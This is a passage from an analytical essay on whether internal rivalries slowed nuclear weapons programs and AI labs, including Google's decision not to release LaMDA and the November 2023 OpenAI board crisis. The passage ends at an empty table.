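China looks like a counterexample. Mao's state was poor, isolated and highly neopatrimonial, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans credited the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who preferred expertise to political reliability and protected his scientists from the party. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many scientists to work on farms and wrecked the nuclear submarine project. Hymans argued that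 if Nie had only met the target, China would probably still not have had a bomb a decade later.

There was conflict in the Chinese leadership too. On Hymans's account, a faction around President Liu Shaoqi wanted orderly administration, and the bomb project did well when that faction had more power and badly when Mao did. One side of the conflict was therefore protecting the work, and China might have taken longer to build the bomb if Mao had simply got his way.

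### Other reasons for the slowdown

An obvious alternative explanation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which brought inspections and export controls and came into force in 1970, the year that divides Hymans's two periods. Hymans replied that these measures were weak until the 1990s, and that inspectors didn't know how large Iraq's program was until the Gulf War exposed it. This is a good answer to the claim that inspectors caught people, but a weaker one to the claim that the treaty made weapons programs harder to run. A project that has to hide can't recruit openly or buy the best parts, even if inspections are weak. Pressure on suppliers also worked before the 1990s, as when France backed out of selling Pakistan a plutonium extraction plant in 1978. South Korea dropped its own project in the 1970s under heavy pressure from the United States, its protector, a decision that is hard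 to attribute to a dictator's meddling.

Hymans thought that leaders often lose interest in the bomb because their programs are going badly, so weaker interest among later rulers may be a result of those problems rather than their cause. He also pointed to France, where Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France decided in December 1954 to build a bomb and several of his successors tried to set the decision aside. French scientists tested one in February 1960 anyway. Veto player theory would predict this for a project that already has its money and staff.

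Poverty explains less about why some programs failed than one might expect. The states that built nuclear weapons were on average poorer when they started than the states that failed, and Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil money. Libya bought a lot of equipment from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, and in 2003 inspectors found much of it still in packing crates.

The reviewers in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013) admired Hymans's book but disagreed about how much management explains. Matthew Fuhrmann thought Hymans had dismissed other causes too quickly. The speed of the American project, for example, is hard to explain without mentioning that the country was fighting the largest war in history. Fuhrmann also noted that the Soviet Union had the second-fastest project despite being neopatrimonial. Hymans had quoted the historian David Holloway on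 how Stalin's physicists kept their autonomy, which supports his claim about scientists but not the one about states. In his reply, Hymans said that "institutions are not destiny" and that an exceptional person like Nie can offset them. That is reasonable, but a theory that allows for exceptional people on both sides becomes difficult to refute.

Gaurav Kampani challenged the Iraqi case. He argued that Saddam mostly left the scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they achieved little. Jafar himself kept information in separate compartments and insisted on an unproven version of the enrichment equipment. Iraq also succeeded with chemical weapons and ballistic missiles under Saddam.

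Braut-Hegghammer (2016) gives a different account in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, based on Iraqi archives and interviews. Saddam knew nothing about nuclear science, and his scientists told him only what suited them. In 1985 they promised an unspecified major breakthrough by 1990. Rival agencies blamed one another for each delay, and scientists spent whole days in meetings arguing over whose fault it was. When the delays became undeniable, the nuclear scientists blamed Kamel's agency, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the program. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the program then began to make some progress, partly because Kamel broke Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. She concluded that Iraq would most likely have had a bomb in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

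Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about Kamel's role in the same years. Hymans argues that Kamel ruined a project that was going fairly well, while Braut-Hegghammer argues that the project was already stuck when he took over, partly because of infighting. Her version fits the theme of internal conflict better, which is a reason to be careful with it, since technical weakness can produce the same endless meetings. As she noted in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), the scientists also stuck to their favorite technologies when these weren't working.

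Even if Hymans is right about everything, his theory is about bad management from above, not rivalry between equals. Kamel wasn't bargaining with Obeidi over the 45 days. A founder who overrules researchers could slow an AI lab in the way Hymans describes without any dispute. The remedies are also nearly opposite, because a meddling boss should leave people alone, while two teams fighting over the same uranium need a boss who will step in. Evidence about rivalry has to come from programs that had rivals.

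### Germany and Japan

Germany's uranium research changed hands several times. In April 1939 Abraham Esau of the Reich Research Council, a civilian body, gathered a group of scientists known as the Uranium Club. Around the outbreak of war the Army Ordnance Office took over the research, drafting the group's core scientists and seizing their equipment. In January 1940 the office took half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, forced out its Dutch director and installed Kurt Diebner, an army physicist. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker calls Diebner the group's most important administrator. According to Hiebert (2023), two physicists at the institute regarded him as a "second rater". They looked instead to Werner Heisenberg, who had a Nobel Prize and had written the group's theory of reactors.

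Heisenberg and Diebner then ran separate reactor experiments, and neither could give the other orders. *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) describes how this division left Heisenberg short of uranium for his last reactor, built in a cave in southwest Germany as the Allies closed in. The reactor hung 664 cubes of uranium in a tank of heavy water and fell short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Later modeling suggests that it might have worked with 50% more cubes, or roughly 1,000 in all. Declassified documents that Koeth found in an American archive showed that Germany had about 400 more cubes of the same size, from an experiment Diebner had abandoned, so by that estimate the two groups together had enough.

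Few historical cases show conflict slowing work as clearly as this one, because the rivals are known and the uranium they held was counted. The rivalry had helped somewhat earlier on. Diebner's group tried uranium cubes while Heisenberg's preferred layers, and the cubes worked better, which is why Heisenberg's last reactor used them. But nobody made Heisenberg switch when the results came in, or moved Diebner's uranium when Diebner no longer needed it.

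The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, also worked on several enrichment methods at once, but General Leslie Groves ran all of it. He stopped the centrifuge work in late 1943, and engineers eventually linked the three remaining kinds of plant, using the output of one as part of the feed for another. Parallel teams seem to have helped where a common boss could combine their work or shut one down.

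A working reactor in 1945 would not have given Germany a bomb, though. A reactor fueled with natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) compares the roughly 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal Germany produced in the whole war with the 100,000 used in X-10, a fairly small American reactor. Even X-10, at its top power of 4 megawatts, would have needed about five and a half years to make the plutonium for one such bomb.

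In the winter of 1941–42, the war in Russia was going badly and the German army wanted projects that would produce results within about nine months. Army Ordnance concluded that the uranium work wouldn't, and handed it back to the Research Council. This was the decision that mattered, and it was a policy, so the lack of a bomb fails the fifth step of the test. Popp and colleagues go further and argue that Germany never started a bomb program. Germany would have had only a small chance of building a bomb even if a coordinated effort had begun by about mid-1940.

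Historians disagree about whether the German scientists were trying to build a bomb. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, held that the research was a nuclear weapons program and that the team knew what it was doing. In a later summary for the Deutsches Museum, Walker judged the German and American projects about level until the summer of 1942. Popp and colleagues answer that the Germans never worked out how a bomb would function, a calculation that two émigré physicists in Birmingham did in a few days in 1940. A critic in Physics Today objected that Walker's claim of a considered decision in 1942 rested mainly on one anonymous army report.

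Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, make the boldest claim, that the scientists deliberately avoided progress so as not to interest the regime in a bomb. They note that fewer than a hundred people worked on the project, spread across 22 institutes in 12 cities, and that nobody ever brought together the groups working on the same problem. They think mismanagement contributed but is not a sufficient explanation. If they are right, the poor coordination was partly a quiet refusal, which no reporter or spy would have recorded as a dispute. But their argument infers intent from what the scientists failed to do, and after the war those scientists had good reasons to say they had held back. In the 2026 paper, Popp and colleagues are more cautious about motives and write that we will never know.

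Japan's army and navy did their atomic research separately for much of the war because they disliked each other. The army backed the physicist Yoshio Nishina at RIKEN, a research institute in Tokyo. Nishina also sat on a navy committee that met from July 1942 to March 1943 and disbanded after estimating that Japan would need ten years to make a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, a different part of the navy then started its own project, F-Go, which duplicated the army's work and went ahead despite the committee's estimate. Japan was short of uranium and nearly everything else, and by all accounts, including the US Department of Energy's in OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, its research did not get very far. The rivalry surely wasted the effort of scarce physicists, but if the ten-year estimate was anywhere near right, cooperation wouldn't have produced a bomb before the war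 ended in 1945.

### The American hydrogen bomb

The quarrel over the hydrogen bomb is the best documented of these cases, partly because the government later held a hearing about it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The physicist Edward Teller wanted an all-out effort to build a much larger weapon, which would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in hydrogen. He had been thinking about it since the war. At the end of October 1949, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, unanimously opposed a crash program. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The commissioners also opposed it, three to two, while senators and the military lobbied hard for it. On January 31, 1950, President Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

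The open dispute over the hydrogen bomb lasted three months, and Los Alamos kept working on the weapon in the meantime. The main obstacle was that nobody knew how to build it. During 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that Teller's design would need far more tritium than he had assumed. Tritium is a rare form of hydrogen, and making it used reactor capacity that could have produced plutonium. Further calculations suggested that the reaction would die out anyway. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, in which the energy of an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel in a separate container before it ignites. Los Alamos tested a device based on this design on November 1, 1952, about twenty months later.

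If the design was the bottleneck, the advisers' opposition delayed the hydrogen bomb by at most three months. Teller thought the delay was much longer. He testified at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that the United States could have had the weapon about four years earlier if it had started work in 1945, and he thought moral support from people like Oppenheimer would have kept enough scientists at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work there during the war, argued in a written reply that the program had needed a new idea, which nobody could have scheduled. Both men had taken sides in the dispute. The calculations of 1950 better support Bethe's account, though more people working on the problem in 1946 might have found the flaw, and then the fix, sooner.

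The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. If the Soviet designers worked independently, a three-month American delay would have postponed the world's first such bomb by three months, but a ten-year delay would have postponed it by only three years.

Conflict also produced a second laboratory. Teller left Los Alamos in 1951 after its director chose someone else to lead the hydrogen bomb work. With help from the Air Force, he campaigned for a rival lab against the wishes of Oppenheimer's committee. The lab opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952. It played no part in the hydrogen bomb test two months later, and its first two test devices, in the spring of 1953, were embarrassing fizzles.

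Livermore later became a real competitor to Los Alamos and designed the compact warhead for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, which entered service in 1960. Its supporters credit competition for such advances. The rivalry did not speed up the first hydrogen bomb, which the original dispute was about, but it probably sped up warhead design over the following decade. Nobody can say how long Los Alamos would have taken alone.

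### Pakistan's two laboratories

Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided in January 1972 to build a nuclear bomb and relied on the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which favored plutonium. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a contractor to a Dutch enrichment plant, returned to Pakistan with knowledge of centrifuges and soon quarreled with the commission. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own organization, later named Khan Research Laboratories.

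Two years later France backed out of the plutonium deal. Luckily, Pakistan had another route, and its first bombs used Khan's enriched uranium. In Nelson's terms, the state had funded two uncertain approaches and one succeeded. It's less clear that Pakistan needed the feud to get this benefit, since the commission already had an enrichment project before Khan took it away. Independence may well have made him faster, because he could buy parts abroad without asking the commission's permission.

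The two organizations were always linked. Khan's centrifuges ran on a uranium gas that the commission produced, and each side had something the other needed. Both also worked on the bomb's design in the early 1980s. In March 1983 the commission carried out a cold test, which sets off the explosives without the fissile core, and Khan's laboratory tested its own design about a year later. They went on to build different missiles, and in May 1998 they competed to conduct the country's first nuclear tests, and the commission won.

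The conflict probably sped up enrichment and then wasted effort on design. The sources are especially doubtful here because admirers of each organization have written much of the history and credit their own side. Even the project's length is debatable. Hymans counts 18 years, ending in about 1990, but counting to the cold tests gives 11 or 12, and counting to the 1998 explosions gives 26.

### The missile the bomber pilots didn't want

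The US Air Force was slow to build long-range ballistic missiles, and open quarrels had little to do with the delay. In 1946 it paid the aircraft maker Convair to study one, but it cancelled the project the following year when budgets shrank. It kept funding bombers and winged missiles, which were more or less pilotless bombers. In 1951 it began a new ballistic missile project, Atlas, with little money.

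The political scientist Edmund Beard argued in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that the United States could have had an ICBM considerably earlier. Career bomber officers ran the Air Force and treated the missile as a distant prospect that didn't deserve much money. This closely resembles Allison's account of the Soviet army and its medium-range missiles.

The technical objection to Beard is that early atomic warheads weighed tons and missiles were inaccurate, so a missile designed in 1947 would have been enormous and not very useful. Light hydrogen warheads, which solved both problems, became a realistic prospect only after the 1952 test. But the Soviet Union built an enormous missile around a heavy warhead and flew it in August 1957, more than a year before an Atlas flew its full range. Some of the American delay therefore came from choosing to build other things. It looks mostly like redirection,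 with money going to aircraft and winged missiles, and it's uncertain how many years an Air Force more eager to build ballistic missiles would have saved.

Internal conflict eventually sped up the Atlas missile program. Trevor Gardner, a civilian official in the Air Force, set up a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann, which reported in February 1954 that the new warheads made the missile practical. That summer the Air Force gave Atlas to a special office under General Bernard Schriever, outside the usual chain of approvals, and President Eisenhower made it a top national priority in September 1955. Before Gardner, nobody with power had argued for the missile, so in a sense there had been too little conflict.

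### What carries over to AI labs

The hydrogen bomb and Japanese programs suggest checking for other bottlenecks before attributing a delay to infighting. While Los Alamos lacked a workable design, an argument in Washington could not delay the hydrogen bomb much. Three months of argument at an AI lab that is waiting for a new data center may also cause little delay, but the same argument in the middle of a training run could cause much more. The Manhattan Project's enrichment plants and the German uranium cubes also suggest asking whether rival teams share a boss who actually moves resources between them. Heisenberg and Diebner had no common boss who cared to do this, but at most AI labs the chief executive fills that role.

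Hymans's claim about autonomy probably carries over too, at least for researchers, though an AI company's deadlines are not backed by prison.

A quarrel over chips should do less damage than a quarrel over uranium, except perhaps where a project needs one very large cluster. A reactor with two-thirds of the uranium it needs can't sustain a chain reaction, so splitting a fixed stock between two groups can leave both without a working reactor. A lab with two-thirds of its chips can still train a model, though a somewhat worse or later one. By the formula from the previous section, losing a third of its chips would delay a lab whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year by about 23 weeks, which is bad but much less damaging than the uranium shortage was to Heisenberg's cave reactor. An AI lab can also buy or rent more chips if it has the money and the supplier has the stock, whereas Germany couldn't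 buy plutonium from anyone.

Secrecy kept nuclear programs from learning from one another as easily as AI labs do. The Germans did not know how far ahead the Americans were, and Diebner could not imitate them. A country could copy another's bomb only through spies, as the Soviet Union did with the American plutonium design. AI companies sell access to their models within months of training them, publish some of their methods and hire one another's staff, so a lab that loses six months to infighting can recover part of that time by imitating its rivals.

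A weapons program has one customer, the state, which can end the work with a single decision, as Army Ordnance nearly did in 1942. An AI company has investors and millions of users, and losing one of them rarely matters. A single government AI project would again have only one customer, along with much of the secrecy of a weapons program.

The biggest difference between nuclear programs and AI labs is probably that most nuclear scientists had nowhere else to go. Saddam could put Jafar under house arrest and then put him back in charge. Even Teller, with powerful friends, couldn't build bombs outside Los Alamos until the government agreed to pay for a second laboratory. An AI researcher who loses an argument can raise money from private investors or join another company. Yugoslavia is the closest nuclear parallel, since its scientists could leave and did. The bomb program declined without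 them, but they took their skills to other employers.

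## A worked case: the chatbot Google did not release

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two Google researchers, built a chatbot years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, lost an argument with their managers about releasing it to the public, and left to start a company. The case is a popular example of a large company's internal politics holding back AI, but applying the seven steps gives a less clear result because Google's caution, the dispute over it, and the pace of Google's research were separate things.

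### From Meena to Bard

De Freitas began the chatbot around 2018 as a side project while he was an engineer at YouTube. Google revealed it in January 2020 under the name Meena. The model had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had people rate whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, humans 86% and the best older chatbot 56%. In the blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not offering a public demo because of concerns about safety and bias, but might share the model with researchers in the coming months.

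The fullest account of what happened next is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023. Its sources are Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the chatbot, and unnamed people familiar with the events. De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed. According to the article, the team asked to release Meena in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and Google's leaders refused. Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind today's language models, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA.

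From 2020 De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives would not allow a public demo. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented two recorded conversations at the company's annual conference, in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. Later that year Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, without promising to release the chatbot. They left and incorporated Character Technologies in November 2021.

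In August 2022 Google let people try LaMDA in an app, but only in a few set scenarios. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to the public through a waiting list on March 21. Shazeer returned to Google in August 2024.

### Why the executives refused

The parties fought over permission to release the chatbot. The company's stated reason for refusing was that the chatbot did not meet the safety and fairness standards in Google's 2018 AI principles. A spokesman told the Journal that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product, and that Google has to be more thoughtful than smaller startups.

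Nemade put more weight on reputation. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler, and Nemade told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that Google's leaders always had public relations in mind. Nemade stopped working on Google's chatbot in 2020, so this is firsthand evidence only for the early refusals. But Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that about a week after ChatGPT appeared, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, also told staff they worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products.

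Protecting the search business is a third possible motive. Google earns money when people click on advertisements next to search results, and TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out in December 2022 that advertisements are awkward to fit into a conversation. This motive is an outsider's inference from Google's incentives. The unnamed current and former employees who spoke to the Journal described a narrower fear, that an embarrassing demo would hurt the search business.

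TheWrap also called LaMDA more capable than ChatGPT. The best evidence against this comes from its own makers. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reported that the model was still below human level on safety and on groundedness (how often reliable sources support its factual claims). Shazeer is also an author, and neither he nor De Freitas had reason to make the chatbot look worse than it was. Bard then made a factual error in its first public demo, and John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that it wasn't really ready to be a product (Business Insider India, *Two Google engineers built a ChatGPT-like AI chatbot years ago*, 2023).

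ChatGPT also made things up, and many people used it anyway. So the executives were right about the chatbot's faults but may have overestimated how much users would mind. Pichai argues that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. Nobody can check this, but a company people rely on for correct answers plausibly has more to lose than a startup. More testing wouldn't have ended the argument, since both sides knew the chatbot's faults and disagreed about whether to take the risk.

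### What Google went on training

The executives' veto covered release, and the training went on. LaMDA's largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Google trained it for about 58 days on 1,024 TPUs, the company's own AI chips. The paper gives each chip's speed as 123 trillion operations a second and the share of that speed in use as 56.5%, so the total is

1,024 × 57.7 days × 86,400 seconds × 123 trillion × 0.565 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations.

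That is slightly more than the 3.1 × 10^23 that OpenAI reported for GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT's model. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) also lists a version for robots and a successor, PaLM 2. Google built image generators too, but kept almost all of these models from users, as Romero (2023) complained in *How Google Plans to Crush OpenAI Before 2023 Ends*.

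Google's co-founder Sergey Brin thinks capability work was slow. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that Google had underinvested in the technology, hadn't necessarily scaled up its computing, and had been too scared to show chatbots to the public. This admission is fairly strong evidence because it goes against the company's interest. But Brin dated the mistake to about the time of the transformer paper in 2017, before Meena existed, so the quarrel over the chatbot can't have started it. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Google's chatbot reached a similar size about a year later.

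Other explanations for Google's slow start don't involve the chatbot either. Pichai suggested on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that OpenAI had seen bigger jumps between models because it was looking at coding, and that Google may have missed that signal. Google had also used transformers in its search engine almost at once, which is closer to redirecting work than losing it. Its researchers were also split between two rival groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

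The refusals may have slowed one kind of capability work, training with human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Pichai said the version of LaMDA he saw was too toxic to release because Google had not fully trained it this way. Public users are a good source of such feedback. Google collected 6,400 dialogs from paid workers to improve LaMDA's conversation, while ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Google could have paid for more dialogs, so the lack of public users probably delayed this work by less than the years it went without a public product.

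### Who chose the delay

Google's leaders decided not to release the chatbot, for reasons they gave at the time, so the delay was deliberate. Their quarrel with De Freitas and Shazeer added pressure to release it, because the two wanted to move faster. If the two had agreed with their bosses from the start, Google would probably not have released a chatbot any sooner.

One possible exception comes from Blake Lemoine, an engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. He told the Journal that Google considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but decided against it when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. If he is right, internal conflict did act as an unplanned brake. But Lemoine has an obvious reason to see himself as the cause. Google, which fired him that year, said that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its confidentiality rules. According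 to Pichai, Google announced the restricted app at that conference because it had nothing safe enough for a full release.

Earlier quarrels may also have shaped the policy. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, said Google fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and complained to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said her research wasn't rigorous enough. The Journal's sources said such episodes left executives wary of public demos. If so, conflict was one cause of the delay, though the delay was still company policy.

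### How long was the delay?

The answer depends on what we assume would have gone differently. The table measures Google's delay up to March 2023, when Bard opened to the public, and the last column shows how much earlier than ChatGPT Google's chatbot would have reached the public.

| What goes differently | Google's release | Google's delay | Lead over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders let researchers use Meena | mid-2020 | 33 months | not public |
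| Leaders open LaMDA when they first show it | May 2021 | 22 months | 18 months |
| Leaders offer a public demo to keep the two men | November 2021 | 16 months | 12 months |
| Lemoine causes no controversy | May 2022 | 10 months | 6 months |
| The two men agree with their leaders | March 2023 | none | none |

The first three rows show outcomes without the policy, and only the last two show outcomes without a conflict. The fourth relies on Lemoine's word. The most reasonable range for the delay caused by Google's release reviews seems to be 16 to 22 months, since Meena was too small and too odd to count as an early ChatGPT. Even that range treats the 2021 chatbot as more like ChatGPT than it was, because it had far less training in following instructions. OpenAI might also have released its first public chatbot sooner if Google had released one.

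Another counterfactual is that OpenAI never released ChatGPT. Pichai thought Google would then have released a chatbot perhaps nine months after ChatGPT's actual release, or about August 2023. He had earlier said "maybe a few months down the line" at a conference in October 2025, according to NDTV. Bard would have arrived at about the same time on the shorter estimate and five months later on the longer one. Nemade believes Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI hadn't pushed it to act. Pichai knew the plans but has an interest in making the miss look narrow, and Nemade had been away from the project for two years by then. Their estimates range from ChatGPT having no effect on Google's release date to Google never releasing a chatbot, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

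### What followed

Character Technologies released chatbots that play characters such as Socrates in September 2022, about ten months after its founding and two months before ChatGPT. Leaving Google got the two men's product to the public in less time than they had spent asking for a release. The company never seriously threatened Google's best models, and the loss of Shazeer may have mattered more. He was away for nearly three years and returned as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal with his startup, according to MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026). The price suggests that Google thought it had lost something valuable, but it also covered the startup's technology, and nobody has shown how much sooner Google's models would have improved with him there. Shazeer helped lead work on Gemini, Google's main family of models, until June 2026, when he left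 again to research methods of building models at OpenAI, according to Chang's *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (2026).

After ChatGPT's release, Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz's summary of WIRED's interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. One AI team was told in an internal memo to prioritize a response, according to Fortune (2023), citing CNBC, though Google would not confirm that a public chatbot was on the way. Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours testing Bard. Bard opened 111 days after ChatGPT, and some employees called its announcement rushed and botched.

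OpenAI's lead lasted much longer than that. Pichai conceded that Google was behind on frontier models, and thought outsiders noticed it catching up with Gemini 2.5, released in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT. By May 2026, Gemini had passed ChatGPT in usefulness, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Google counted 900 million regular users. If a release veto had been Google's only problem, its chips and researchers should have let it catch up sooner. The slow catch-up fits better with Brin's complaint about years of underinvestment.

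### Did the brake end up speeding the field?

One could argue that Google's restraint backfired because waiting let a startup surprise the company, which set off a race. By Pichai's figures, Google's yearly capital spending has since grown from about $30 billion to about $180 billion, and much of this pays for AI.

However, an earlier Google release would probably have set off a race as well. If Google had released LaMDA to the public in May 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft would have had 18 more months to respond. Google's restraint sped up the field overall only if the rush that began in late 2022 more than made up for any progress lost in the quieter months before it. Some of the work also came before the rush. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so the excitement over ChatGPT can't have hastened that training run. Google had also trained PaLM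 before ChatGPT came out.

Holding back products also did little to keep Google's ideas from its rivals. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built on it with the help of former Google researchers such as Ilya Sutskever.

The missing evidence is mostly inside Google. The most useful documents would be its plans for chips and training runs from October 2022 and from the following spring. If the October plans already had the first Gemini model at the same size and on the same schedule, the panic changed only what Google released. If Google later brought the training run forward or moved thousands of chips to it, then ChatGPT sped up Google's capability work, and one could start to ask whether an earlier Google chatbot would have sped up OpenAI's. Investors' memos from 2021 and 2022 might help answer that, by showing whether OpenAI could have raised as much money if Google already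 had a popular chatbot.

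## Boards and fights over who controls the lab

Google's executives refused to release the chatbot, and De Freitas and Shazeer could only leave. But executives answer to a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and must approve a merger or a sale of new shares. A board can also order a company to hold back a model or stop training one. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had more freedom than most because OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business. They answered to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, and the investors in the business couldn't vote them out.

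A board can't make people keep working, though. Staff can resign, investors can withhold further funding, and whoever owns the computers (Microsoft, in OpenAI's case) can offer them to somebody else.

A board also learns most of what it knows from the chief executive, so it may not know about a release in time to stop it. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board found out about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman replied that he disagreed strongly with her recollection. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that Altman told the directors a safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one.

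### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday, November 16, four of OpenAI's six directors decided to fire Altman. They were Toner, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and two outside technology executives, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman.

On Friday the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. By evening the research director, Jakub Pachocki, and two other researchers were reportedly leaving, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and helped provide its computing power, said it remained committed to Murati and her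 team.

On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. Both investors and staff had money at stake, because employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

On Sunday, Altman came to the office to negotiate, with Murati now pushing for his return. The talks failed, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. They also approached Anthropic about a merger, but it did not happen. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

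By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all employees. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the firing. Not everyone who signed supported Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, later testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

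Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, joined him.

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the right to fire Altman. They lost because their staff could go to another employer and keep the same computers and the same boss. Bendor and Hammond thought this kind of outside support could give subordinates power over their superiors.

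### Why the directors acted

Much of what outsiders know about the directors' reasons comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought in 2024 and that went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. McCauley testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it, and was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had also begun to doubt that the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business. Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

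Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That article also reports that Murati accused Musk of creating chaos, which looks like an error, since she joined OpenAI the year Musk left. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse.

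An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted this and dismissed his claims on May 18 (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The trial therefore produced sworn testimony, emails and a private journal, but no ruling on whether Altman misled his board or broke a promise to Musk. Musk said he would appeal. Most of the main witnesses had something to gain or lose. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, Musk owned a competitor, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

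In the days after the firing, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the directors about a powerful new discovery called Q*, and many people concluded that the board had been trying to stop something dangerous. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only this summary, and WilmerHale's client was the board that had reinstated Altman. Toner has said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was part of the dispute, but her complaint was about what the board could know, not how fast the research was going. The directors don't seem to have wanted a slowdown, so if the crisis caused one, it would count as an unplanned brake.

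### Was there a delay?

The release dates show no sign of one.

| Model | Release | Weeks since the model above |
|---|---|---|
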